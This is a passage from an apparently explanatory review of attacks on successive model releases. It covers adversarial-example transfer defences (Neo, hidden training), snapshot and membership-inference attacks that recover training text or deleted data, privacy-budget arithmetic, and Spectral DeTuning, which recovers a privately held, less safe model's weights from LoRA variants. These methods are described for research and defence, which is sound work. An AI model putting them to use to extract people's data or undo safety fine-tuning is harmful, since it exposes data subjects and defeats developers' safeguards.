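The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the label. Suppose a leaked model gives an altered image's false label a probability of 0.99, and the new version gives it 0.30. The losses are 0.01 and 1.20, so their difference, Δ, is 1.19. For an ordinary image, both models usually have similar losses and Δ is close to zero. The provider sets the threshold by deciding how many ordinary images it is willing to reject.

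Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four image tasks. After one leak, with the filter off, adversarial examples computed on the old version still fooled the new one 86.6 percent of the time on average, so the secret images alone gave little protection. With the threshold set to reject 5 percent of ordinary images, the filter caught at least 99.3 percent of the adversarial examples, and the new versions were at most 0.6 points less accurate than a standard model. Neo kept attacks' success rate at or below 20 percent for about 7 to 11 leaks, depending on the task and the attack.

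Rejecting 5 percent of ordinary inputs is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, the filter blocks about 500 legitimate uploads for each attack. After a single leak, a threshold that rejected only 1 percent of ordinary inputs still caught at least 98.9 percent of attacks. If no false alarms were allowed, though, Neo was guaranteed to withstand only about four leaks.

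The filter also has to run every leaked version on every input, which raised the processing time for a CIFAR-10 image from 5 to 35 milliseconds after seven leaks. Because the server stores all those versions, someone who breaks in for the first time gets them all.

Shan and colleagues also designed seven attacks to get around their own filter. In some, they looked for adversarial examples that fit the leaked model less closely. In one of these attacks, fewer than 36 percent of the examples fooled the new version, and 37 percent of those passed the filter, so at most about 13 percent did both. In other attacks, they first modified the leaked model, for example by deleting some of its weights and retraining it, or by trying to make it forget the secret images. The most successful attack reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by 1.7.

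These tests are encouraging, but defences that passed their designers' own tests have often been broken later. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Shan and colleagues cite this work and expect that someone could design stronger attacks on Neo as well.

### Hidden training, step by step

Neo chooses its extra images at random and relies on the filter to stop attacks that transfer. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, instead chose the extra data so that fewer attacks would transfer at all. They call the method hidden training:

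1. The provider trains an ordinary model and records its features, the internal list of numbers that the model computes for each image before choosing a category.
2. The provider chooses one point in this feature space, away from the task's own data. To find one, it takes the features of an image at the edge of a category and multiplies them by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves the point further out.
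3. The provider builds images that map to this point. It starts with 2,000 artificial images from a generator and adjusts their pixels until the original model's features for them are close to the chosen point. What the images look like does not matter.
4. It labels all these images as the category it wants to protect, which is the one the attacker wants the model to output. For a filter that screens uploads, this would be "acceptable".
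5. It trains a new model from scratch on the original data plus the hidden images. By default, there are a fifth as many hidden images as there are training images in the protected category.
6. It repeats the process with other points, attacks the resulting models using the leaked versions, and deploys the one that is fooled least often.

The hidden images all come from one point so that they move the model's decision boundary in one direction. Images from several points could move it in different directions, and their effects would partly cancel out.

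### When two versions share no weaknesses

Ding and colleagues explain why this should work with the example of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a straight boundary midway across the narrowest gap between two classes of training data. Each input is a point on a plane with a vertical coordinate between −30 and 30. The positive training points fill a circle of radius 1 around (100, 0), and the negative ones fill a circle around (−100, 0). Elsewhere, inputs are positive to the right of the vertical axis and negative to the left, except within 0.1 of the axis, where the labels are reversed, so no straight boundary can classify every input correctly.

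The attacker wants a negative input that the model labels positive. The model's attackable region is the set of all such inputs, however much the attacker would have to change an ordinary input to reach them. If A₁ and A₂ are the attackable regions of two versions, the transfer from the first to the second is

transfer = area of the overlap between A₁ and A₂ / area of A₁

Without hidden data, the boundary is vertical. In the first version, a hidden point labelled positive near the bottom of the plane tilts the boundary so that the positive side extends further left in the lower half, so the attackable region lies mostly there. In the second version, a hidden point near the top tilts the boundary the other way, and the attackable region lies mostly in the upper half.

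Under the theorem, transfer is exactly zero when the boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross more than 0.1 to the right of zero (the proof also allows them to cross at exactly 0.1). In the worked example, the boundaries are y = 7(x − 0.1) and y = −7(x − 0.1). Each attackable region has an area of 61.39, and the two do not overlap, so transfer is 0/61.39 = 0.

Hidden training cannot produce these two boundaries. Adding a positive point can only move the boundary towards the negative circle, so every boundary it produces crosses the horizontal axis at zero or further left. Two such boundaries with opposite slopes cannot meet to the right of zero. The closest achievable pair with the same slopes is y = 7x and y = −7x. Their attackable regions each have an area of about 64.4 and overlap by 0.07, so transfer is about 0.1 percent. The idea still works, although transfer cannot be exactly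 zero.

The example also shows why random hidden points are unreliable. Two random points have a 50 percent chance of falling on the same side of the horizontal axis, in which case the boundaries tilt the same way and the regions overlap heavily. Ding and colleagues have no equivalent proof for neural networks, and the distance between hidden points did not predict which versions would resist attack, so they train many candidates and test them.

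### Results on three image tasks

For each task, Ding and colleagues trained 50 models with hidden data and picked a sequence of eight. They measured transfer between two versions by using PGD to make 1,000 adversarial examples that fooled the first, then counting how many also made the second give the label the attacker wanted.

| Task | Accuracy of original model | Mean accuracy with hidden training | Mean transfer between two versions |
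|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin-cancer images | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

The hidden images hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 and face data. On the small skin-cancer dataset, they may have helped by adding variety to the training data.

Two versions that are each 91.4 percent accurate can disagree on at most about 17 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the average pair disagreed on about 81 percent of attacked images. A replacement needs this kind of disagreement under the limit from Hsu and colleagues, and a comparison on ordinary images would largely miss it.

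Picking eight models out of 50 lowers the transfer rates, but it doesn't seem to explain all of the effect. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues tested attacks built on one version, whose attacks transferred poorly on average, against the other 49 models. The transfer rate was below 20 percent for 25 of the models and below 40 percent for all 49. These rates are for attacks built on a single version, and an attacker who combines several leaked versions does considerably better.

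By default the method protects one category. This suits an upload filter, where attackers all want the same answer, better than a face-recognition system, where they might want to impersonate anyone. Ding and colleagues also protected three categories at once and report similar results. But protecting many categories of a large model would take a lot of computation, and they did not test the method on ImageNet.

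### Why a new random seed is not enough

A provider could retrain much more simply by keeping the same data and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, or the order of the data. Neither change affects the linear classifier, because the training data determine a single best boundary. Neural networks can end up with different weights, but training on the same data tends to give them similar boundaries. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, versions that differed only in seed or data order were easier to fool with attacks built on earlier versions than versions with hidden data were.

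In Hong and colleagues' experiments, attacks prepared on an independently trained ResNet50 transferred well to the target even though the two models shared no weights, which supports the same conclusion. However, the attacks only had to cause any wrong answer, which is easier than forcing a particular one.

Changing the architecture doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Shan and colleagues used an existing method to train models that share few adversarial examples, and gave each version a different architecture and training algorithm. This defense still withstood fewer than two leaks on average.

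### Whether ordinary releases get the same protection

Ding and colleagues trained every version from scratch and selected versions for their resistance to earlier attacks. An ordinary update often starts from the old weights and changes as little as possible, so that the product keeps working as customers expect. Attacks on the old version could transfer to such an update at a rate much higher than 19 percent, and the provider would have to test the update to find out.

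The protection also requires the current version's weights to stay private. If a provider publishes each new version, attackers can work on it directly and no longer need to transfer attacks from an older one. The method suits a provider that published an earlier version or had it stolen, but now offers only query access. After a theft, the provider has to notice the breach before it can replace the model. For this, Ding and colleagues rely on intrusion detection and on tracing harmful errors back to the model.

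Keeping the training data secret also matters. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how Neo worked and had its image generator, but had only 10 percent of the original training data and did not know which extra images the provider had used. An attacker with the full training set could build many versions and look for adversarial examples that fool most of them. Training many substitute models worked well against Gmail's file classifier. Neither group tested this kind of attacker against its own versions, so the defence is least certain for models trained on public data.

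Training dozens of candidates is practical only for small models. On a single graphics card, the original skin-cancer model takes about half an hour to train for ten passes through the data, but the pool of 50 takes about 46 hours. A provider could train fewer candidates, but it would then have fewer to choose from when looking for one that resists earlier attacks.

Ding and colleagues tested only attacks prepared without querying the new version. In a hybrid attack, which also queries the new version, an old version might still provide a useful first guess at the gradient even when few of its adversarial examples transfer directly. Shan and colleagues leave query attacks to other defences. Ding and colleagues also did not attack the new versions with examples from an unrelated surrogate, so their results do not show how much of the remaining 19 percent comes from the leak.

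## The case that repeated releases leak training data

A new version of a model can harm the people whose data it was trained on, even if it resists every attack on the previous version. Providers usually update a model by training it on different data. Someone who can query both versions may be able to compare their outputs and infer what data caused the differences. Researchers call this a snapshot attack.

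Two averages can together reveal a salary that neither reveals alone. Suppose a company reports that its 99 employees earn $50,000 on average and then, after one more person joins, that its 100 employees earn $50,500. The total has risen from $4,950,000 to $5,050,000, so the new employee earns $100,000.

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (2023), by Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, generalizes this example. Suppose each of n records consists of d numbers. An attacker who sees only the average needs d to be much larger than n to tell reliably whether a given record is included. An attacker who sees the average before and after t new records arrive can compute the average of those t records, so d only has to be much larger than t. With 10,000 records of 1,000 numbers each, an attacker would struggle to identify members from the final average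 alone, but could identify the last ten records if they arrived in a separate update.

### From a change in outputs to the data behind it

An attacker comparing two versions of a neural network has to learn how changes in outputs relate to changes in the training data, because subtracting one network from the other doesn't directly reveal the data. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) describes such an attack on classifiers. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the model before and after an update and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. With ten categories, this gives a list of 1,000 differences. The attacker also trains a stand-in for the target (a shadow model) and makes 10,000 copies of it, each updated with known data. The attacker then uses these copies to train another network to infer the update data from the differences.

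When the update consisted of a single image, this attack correctly identified the image's category 96 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68 percent on MNIST, compared with 10 percent by chance. Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the image. By their measure of pixel error, the reconstructions were 22 percent better than a random image from the right category on MNIST and 107 percent better on CIFAR-10.

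The experiments showed that the outputs leak some information, but few providers update a model with only one image, and the attack is less accurate on larger updates. With 100 CIFAR-10 images in the update, it identified the most common category only 29 percent of the time. The main experiments also favoured the attacker, who knew the target's architecture and had data of the same kind.

### Recovering text from a language model

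Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, recovered phrases from updates without a shadow model or any data of their own. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their differential score adds up how much these probabilities rose between the old model and the new one:

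score of a phrase = sum over its tokens of (new model's probability − old model's probability)

Each probability depends on the tokens before it. Here is an invented example with two three-word phrases:

| Phrase | Old model | New model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana has lupus" | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.04 + 0.58 + 0.80 = 1.42 |
| "See you tomorrow" | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.81, 0.39 | 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01 |

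An attacker with only the new model would find the second phrase about four times as likely as the first, and would have no reason to notice Dana. The differential score ranks the phrase about Dana first because only that phrase became much more likely. A relative version of the score divides each rise by the old probability, which gives 4 + 29 + 16 = 49 for the first phrase. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found this version less sensitive to the random differences between any two training runs.

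A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to score, so the attacker builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings. This search can miss a phrase that starts with common words, because an update barely changes those words' probabilities.

The researchers measured the leak by planting invented sentences in the new training data. In one test they added five copies of a five-word sentence made of rare words to 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. The sentence scored 2.83 out of 5 on a recurrent network and 3.22 on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A sentence that began with common words and ended with rare ones scored only 0.74 on the recurrent network and 0.18 on the transformer.

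In a more realistic test, they retrained a Reddit model with added messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the comparison returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the new model alone did not find it among 10,000 results.

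Other phrases were harder to recover. The attacker needed the first four words of "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurred three times, before the last word ranked first. Some high-scoring phrases, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", did not occur in the messages. The attack thus reveals the topic of an update more reliably than its exact wording, and the attacker cannot always tell a real sentence from an invented one.

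Mixing the private text with harmless new text did not hide it. When the provider retrained from scratch, the score of a planted sentence stayed at about 3.03 whether the harmless text was 20 or 100 percent of the size of the original dataset. Continuing to train the old model on the new data gave scores of 3.25 to 3.56. But when the provider trained the model once more on other public data and released only the final result, the score fell to 0.26. A provider may therefore leak less by skipping a release than by publishing every intermediate version.

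The attack also needs the probability of every token. Returning only the few most likely tokens from the new model reduced the leak without making those outputs less useful.

### Membership inference over a series of updates

Often the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the provider trained on it. A common test uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training data. But some records are easy to predict and have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. Suppose the new model's loss is 0.3 on record A and 1.5 on record B, so A looks more like training data. If the old model's loss was also 0.3 on A but 3.0 on B, then B is more likely to have been in the data used for the update, because only its loss fell.

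Jagielski and colleagues combined the evidence from two models by taking the difference or the ratio of their scores. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the old model adds nothing if the attacker keeps only a yes-or-no guess from each model instead of these scores.

The table shows the accuracy of their loss-based attacks when the update was small (10 to 250 records). Half of the candidate records were in the update, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Each cell gives the best accuracy with the new model alone, then with both models.

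| Dataset | Update used new data only | Update used all data |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing images (FMNIST) | 53% → 72% | 52% → 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% → 68% | 59% → 63% |
| Shopping histories | 51% → 58% | 51% → 55% |
| Film reviews | 50% → 63% | 50% → 58% |

A stronger score, which uses shadow models to estimate each record's normal loss, raised the best result on the clothing images to 79 percent, compared with 52 percent for the new model alone. This 27-point gain shrank to 18 points when the update grew from 10 images to 320.

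Average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who flagged only the records that seemed most likely to be in the update found 17 percent of the records in it, and 85 percent of the flags were correct. The 85 percent figure also depends on half of the candidates being in the update. If only one candidate in 100 were, about 5 percent of the same attack's flags would be correct. An attacker with a short list of likely people is therefore a greater threat than one who searches a whole population.

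Sudden changes in the data made the leak worse. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to tell vehicles from animals using images of aeroplanes and cats, then updated it with images that included cars and birds. As the share of cars and birds in the update rose from 20 to 100 percent, the attack's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 percent. The model had to change more to fit the unfamiliar images, so it fitted those particular images more closely.

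With a longer series of releases, an attacker can also try to work out when a record entered the data by comparing each version with the one before it. This timing can itself be sensitive, since the date a patient joined a medical dataset may show when the patient fell ill. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 50.8 percent of the time with two updates, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 38.1 percent of the time with eight updates, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. More releases made the task harder, but the attack went from about twice as accurate as guessing to about six times as accurate.

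The intermediate versions did not always help answer the simpler question of whether a record was in any update. Comparing every consecutive pair of models worked best on CIFAR-10, but comparing only the first and last models worked better on the shopping histories.

### How deleting data can expose it

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data. The most thorough response is exact unlearning, which usually means retraining the model without that data. But an attacker who kept the old model can run a snapshot attack in reverse, looking for text that is less likely under the new model than under the old one.

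Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each one on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the original public model without a tenth of the data. The attacker knows the start of a deleted passage and chooses each next token v by the score

log p_new(v) + w × (log p_old(v) − log p_new(v))

with w greater than 1. When w is 2, this ranks tokens by p_old²/p_new. Suppose a deleted medical note continues with "tinnitus". The old model gives "headaches" a probability of 0.40 and "tinnitus" 0.30, while the retrained model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The old model alone would choose "headaches". In the comparison, "headaches" gets 0.40²/0.40 = 0.4 and "tinnitus" gets 0.30²/0.05 = 1.8, so the attacker chooses the deleted word. A filter removes tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely,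 since a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large by accident.

The table gives the share of deleted passages whose continuation the attacker reproduced exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
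| Invented biographies | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion worked well against attackers who had only the new model, but it increased leakage to those with the old model by 2.5 to 12.3 points. In a test with simulated patient records, where the attacker might know a patient's name, birth date and visit date, the success rate rose from 14 to 21 percent. A person who asks for erasure may therefore become more exposed to people who kept the old model. An attacker who saved the old model's output probabilities for the right passages doesn't need its weights.

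Neither of the two defences in the study worked well. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the provider had deleted reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding noise during retraining could reduce it to roughly what an attacker could achieve with the old model alone, but that much noise also made the model lose most of what it had learned from the remaining data.

Companies that fine-tune a public model face the same problem, because everyone already has the earlier version. One attack on fine-tuned image generators compares the base model with the fine-tuned one to extract the images used for fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues adapted their method from it. The newsgroup experiments suggest that text is at risk too. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training on the newsgroup messages alone, the phrase "Little resistance was offered", which occurred 12 times, had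 a relative score of 215, compared with 22 after retraining on everything.

A deletion can also reveal what the provider chose to delete. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image and video generators that a publisher had edited to stop producing certain concepts. The attacker has the weights of the original and edited models and a list of candidate words. The attacker finds the directions in which the weights changed, then picks the words whose internal representations best account for those directions. The number of erased concepts is estimated from the point at which no remaining candidate stands out from the others.

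On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator, this attack recovered the exact set of erased objects in 94 to 100 percent of cases, for sets of up to 20. Comparing the images that the two models generated found only 16 to 52 percent of five erased objects, depending on the editing method, even when the attacker knew there were five. The attack might also expose people who asked a publisher to remove their likeness, but the main tests used everyday objects. It requires the weights of both versions, so it does not threaten a provider that offers only query access.

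### How privacy budgets add up

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, including one who has every snapshot. A training method is differentially private with budget ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1. A second number, δ, allows for a small chance of a larger change.

Jagielski and colleagues translate the privacy budget ε into a limit on membership inference. If half of the candidates are members and δ is negligible, at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of an attacker's membership claims can be correct. For an ε of 0.1, the limit is 52.5 percent, barely better than guessing.

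The budgets of successive releases add up because each release may multiply the probabilities again. One hundred releases at 0.1 each cost 10 by simple addition. This assumes that every release gives away as much as it possibly can, which is very unlikely when the noise in each one is independent. A standard result called advanced composition allows for this. For k releases with budget ε each, it gives

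total budget = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ = 0.00001, the natural logarithm is 11.51, and the total for 100 releases is

0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) + 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85

At these settings, the improvement comes only after 28 releases. Up to that point, simple addition gives the smaller total. Even a total of 5.85 is a weak guarantee, since it allows up to 99.7 percent of the attacker's accusations to be correct. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but the provider can no longer rule out accuracy that high.

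These totals apply to a record that the provider uses in every release. If each update starts from the last published model and trains only on new records, a record's total stays at 0.1 however many releases follow, because earlier versions do not depend on it and later versions depend on it only through a model that was already private. If the provider instead retrains on all its data for each release, the total for the oldest records after 100 releases is 10, or 5.85 by advanced composition.

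The privacy loss for a record is counted once only if the provider does not use the record again, even to tune later versions. If a person's data arrives in ten separate updates, their privacy loss is counted ten times.

The attack results seem to favour the opposite policy, training on all the data. In the membership experiments with small updates, training only on new data leaked more than training on everything. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked differentially private updates, they could demonstrate a leak within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical limit for updates on new data alone, and no leak for updates on all the data. But they measured a single update. Training on everything exposes a record repeatedly, though more weakly each time than the single exposure it gets from training on new data alone. The safer policy therefore depends on the number of releases, and no experiment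 here followed differentially private updates through a long series.

Privacy can also reduce accuracy. On the clothing images, a private model with a budget of 0.2 or more was about 75 percent accurate, compared with 79.5 percent without privacy. The drop was larger for a small language model that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained with a budget of 5. Its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23 percent to 12 percent. They also point out that the budget for hiding a group of records grows with the size of the group. A guarantee strong enough to hide everything in an update would therefore stop the new model from being much better than the old one, whatever the training method.

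### Many good models trained on the same data

Repeated releases can leak training data even when the data never changes. Hsu and colleagues, whose work on switching between equally accurate models is described in the previous section, also studied what happens when an owner discloses many such models, for example to satisfy a regulator. They call all the models that perform within a small margin of the best one a Rashomon set.

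A single small model reveals little. Their first theorem concerns decision trees, which sort a record by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The information that a tree carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to

number of leaves × log(number of features)

where the leaves are the tree's end points. The proof counts how many different trees are possible. With four leaves and 30 features there are at most about 17 million, so learning which one the owner published gives an attacker at most about 24 bits. A training set of 100 records with 30 yes-or-no features contains 3,000 bits. But 125 such trees could together carry 3,000 bits, so at that point the bound no longer protects the data.

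A second theorem describes how the leak grows with the number of models. Let p be the share of training records with a given set of features that have a positive label. The attacker estimates p by averaging the predictions of m models picked at random from a set of N. If the whole set has mean prediction μ and variance σ², the expected error is at most

√( (p − μ)² + (N − m) × σ² / ((N − 1) × m) )

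Suppose p is 0.75 and 80 percent of 1,000 trees predict a positive label, so that μ is 0.8 and σ² is 0.16. The limit on the error is 0.40 with one tree, 0.14 with ten and 0.06 with 100, so most of the gain comes from the early releases. The limit can never fall below 0.05, because μ differs from p by that much.

A third theorem bounds how much an attacker can gain from one more model. Adding it to a weighted average of the earlier models can bring the attacker closer to the truth by no more than the new model's distance from the nearest such average. A release that is close to a weighted average of earlier ones therefore reveals almost nothing new in this sense, while a very different model may reveal more.

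To test this, Hsu and colleagues drew 100 records from each of six datasets on subjects such as credit risk and reoffending. They computed thousands of near-optimal decision trees for each dataset, then used an existing program to reconstruct the training data from up to 200 of them. Trees chosen to disagree with one another allowed better reconstruction than trees chosen to resemble the best one. Trees spaced evenly between these extremes leaked even more, so disagreement alone does not determine how much a selection reveals. The trees with the fewest leaves leaked the least individually, but when the attacker had many of them, they leaked more than larger trees did.

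The same variety lets the owner switch to a tree that an attack did not fool, which is useful because a single model is easy to fool. Hsu and colleagues proved that a short list of if-then rules is fragile when both classes are common. If the first rule predicts "no" based on one feature, changing that feature alone turns any "yes" into a "no". In their tests on three datasets, changing one feature per record cut the accuracy of all but one of the trees by at least 60 points.

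They measured both effects together by selecting increasing numbers of trees from each set. As the number grew, the best tree in the selection became more accurate under an attack aimed at the optimal tree, while the error in reconstructing the data fell. On the reoffending data, accuracy under attack rose by about two points for each one-point drop in reconstruction error. On one of the credit datasets, it rose by about one point.

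The owner can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping the set private, as Hsu and colleagues recommend. The leak comes from disclosing the alternatives, which the owner doesn't need to do to switch between them. But if the owner publishes the weights of each replacement, repeated switching gradually discloses the set anyway.

The reconstruction results come from very small training sets, and an attacker can learn what the data looks like overall without learning who is in it. In a dataset of n records, changing K of them changes the gap between each model's performance and the best model's by at most 2K/n. With 10,000 records, one person's data changes this gap by at most 0.0002, so the set of good models barely depends on that person. This is reassuring for large datasets, but it is not differential privacy, because a single model entering or leaving the set could still reveal that someone's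 data was used.

The evidence for neural networks is thinner. Hsu and colleagues tested membership inference rather than reconstruction, on three small datasets. The risk sometimes rose as the attacker gained access to more networks. They also tested switching between ten image classifiers that shared most of their weights. An attack reduced its target's accuracy from 97 to 44 percent. The other nine averaged 62 percent on the same images, so switching recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. They did not measure privacy in that test, because they expected the shared weights to leak much the same information whichever model the owner chose.

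### When leaked data makes a model easier to fool

A data leak does not by itself help anyone fool a model. An attacker who learns that a patient's record was in an update still doesn't know which pixels to change. A small update may expose the few records in it while leaving the model's decisions almost unchanged, in which case old adversarial examples work as well as before.

Leaked data helps with evasion when the attacker needs it to train a better surrogate. This would matter most for defences such as Neo that rely on secret extra images, because an attacker who recovered them could train a much closer copy of the protected version. A few recovered sentences or images would not be enough, and recovering a dataset that is already public would not help.

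Small decision trees may be the clearest case. An algorithm can list every near-optimal tree for a given dataset, so an attacker who reconstructed the data accurately could compute the alternatives the owner was holding back and prepare attacks on them in advance. Even then, a single attack might not work on all of them. When Hsu and colleagues searched for changes that would fool up to ten varied trees at once, the attack on each tree became weaker as they added more trees.

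## What comparing the weights of several variants reveals

Comparing releases can expose a model that the provider never published. Suppose a developer trains a large model, keeps it private because it would answer dangerous requests, and publishes several safer variants fine-tuned from it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that an outsider can sometimes calculate the private model's weights from the variants alone. Earlier attacks could make safety-trained models misbehave, but this one recovers the original weights almost exactly. It requires enough variants, and can succeed with five but cannot work with only two.

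### How low-rank updates expose their source

The attack exploits a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a change that is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices are 64 numbers wide, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving comes at the cost of flexibility, because the change has a rank of at most 64. (The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent of one another.)

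The developer can add the change to W and publish only the sum. One such sum reveals little about W, because there are endless ways to split it into a source and a low-rank change. Several sums reveal more, because W is the same in all of them. Horwitz and colleagues look for a single shared matrix W, and a separate change Mᵢ for each published variant W′ᵢ, that together make this total as small as possible:

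sum over all variants of ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

Spectral DeTuning starts with the average of the variants as its guess for W. It subtracts the guess from each variant and keeps the r strongest directions of the difference as that variant's change. Then it removes these changes from the variants, averages what is left to get a better guess, and repeats. The attacker needs the variants' weights but no training data, and never has to run the models.

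### Why two variants are too few and three can be enough

Horwitz and colleagues do not derive a minimum number of variants. The following argument is not theirs, but it needs only basic linear algebra.

Here diag(a,b,c) means the 3 by 3 matrix with a, b and c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is the number of non-zero diagonal entries. Suppose the true source is the zero matrix, each fine-tuning change has rank one, and the developer publishes diag(1,0,0) and diag(0,1,0). An attacker cannot tell whether the source was zero or diag(1,1,0), because both imply changes of rank one. A third release, diag(0,0,1), rules out diag(1,1,0), because the change between them would have rank three.

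| Release | Change if the source is zero | Change if the source is diag(1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1,0,0) | diag(1,0,0), rank 1 | diag(0,−1,0), rank 1 |
| diag(0,1,0) | diag(0,1,0), rank 1 | diag(−1,0,0), rank 1 |
| diag(0,0,1) | diag(0,0,1), rank 1 | diag(−1,−1,1), rank 3 |

With all three releases, Spectral DeTuning starts from their average, diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its next two estimates are diag(1/9, 1/9, 1/9) and diag(1/27, 1/27, 1/27), so the estimates quickly approach zero. With only the first two releases, it starts at diag(1/2, 1/2, 0), which is halfway between the two possible sources, and the data don't favour either one.

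Any two variants leave the same ambiguity. If their weights are W + M₁ and W + M₂, then a base of W + M₁ + M₂, with changes of −M₂ and −M₁, fits them as well as W does.

Now take three changes of rank r that are independent, meaning that no direction in one is a combination of directions in the other two. This requires 3r to be no larger than either dimension of the matrix. Suppose the attacker's candidate for the source is wrong by some matrix X:

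1. The candidate implies changes of M₁ − X and M₂ − X, and it fits only if both have rank at most r.
2. Subtracting one from the other cancels X and leaves M₁ − M₂, which has rank 2r.
3. Two matrices of rank r can differ by a matrix of rank 2r only if all their directions also appear in that difference. X can therefore contain only directions that come from M₁ and M₂.
4. By the same reasoning, X can contain only directions from M₁ and M₃, and only directions from M₂ and M₃.
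5. Because the changes are independent, no direction meets all three conditions. X must be zero, so the candidate is the true source.

The argument fails if the changes share a part. Suppose the developer safety-trains the private model once and then makes every variant from the result. The safety-trained model fits the variants at least as well as the original does, so the attacker would recover the safety-trained model instead. Comparing variants can recover only their latest common ancestor, so a developer can use this approach to keep an earlier, less safe model out of reach.

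### What the attack recovered

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on three models whose weights were already public, so they could check the results: an image classifier (a vision transformer), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the language model Mistral-7B. They collected 15 variants of each, with two sets for Mistral, one trained on conversations and one trained further on ratings of which answers are better. The Stable Diffusion variants came from CivitAI, a public marketplace where users share their own fine-tuned models.

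The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the average squared difference from the true weights. At −16, a typical weight is off by about 0.00000001.

| Source | Variants used | Error of one variant | Error of their average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral, conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
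| Mistral, preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, images from the Stable Diffusion variants scored 0.51 against the original's images, and images from the recovered model scored 0.009. But a small weight error did not guarantee similar behavior. The preference-trained Mistral variants gave the lowest weight error, but the recovered model's text matched the original's only when the attack used eight variants.

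All these tests used more than three variants. Three can be enough to make the answer unique, but the search may still fail to find it. Higher ranks make the search harder. With five variants of the image classifier, the error was −15.6 at rank 8 and −13.5 at rank 16, but −4.8 at rank 32, hardly better than a single variant. At rank 32, 3r is only 96, far smaller than the model's matrices, so the search failed even though the variants probably determined the answer. (A second table in the paper gives −9.6 at rank 32 for what its caption says is the same number of variants. One caption is presumably wrong, but the error rises sharply with rank in both tables.)

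The first Mistral set may have needed 12 variants because their changes overlapped. Horwitz and colleagues trained each variant on a random 80 percent of the same conversations. If the changes had been unrelated, averaging 12 variants would have cut the squared error about twelvefold, but it fell only about fourfold. Averaging the eight preference-trained variants cut it about sevenfold, so those changes seem to have had less in common.

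An attacker who doesn't know the rank of each variant's change can work it out by comparing variants. The difference between two variants usually has a rank equal to the sum of the ranks of their changes. If three variants differ from one another by ranks of 24, 40 and 48, for example, the ranks of their changes must be 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations and got the right ranks every time. The comparison also exposes a variant made from a different source, because the difference between it and the others has full rank. The computation takes under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards.

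### Whether real releases are exposed

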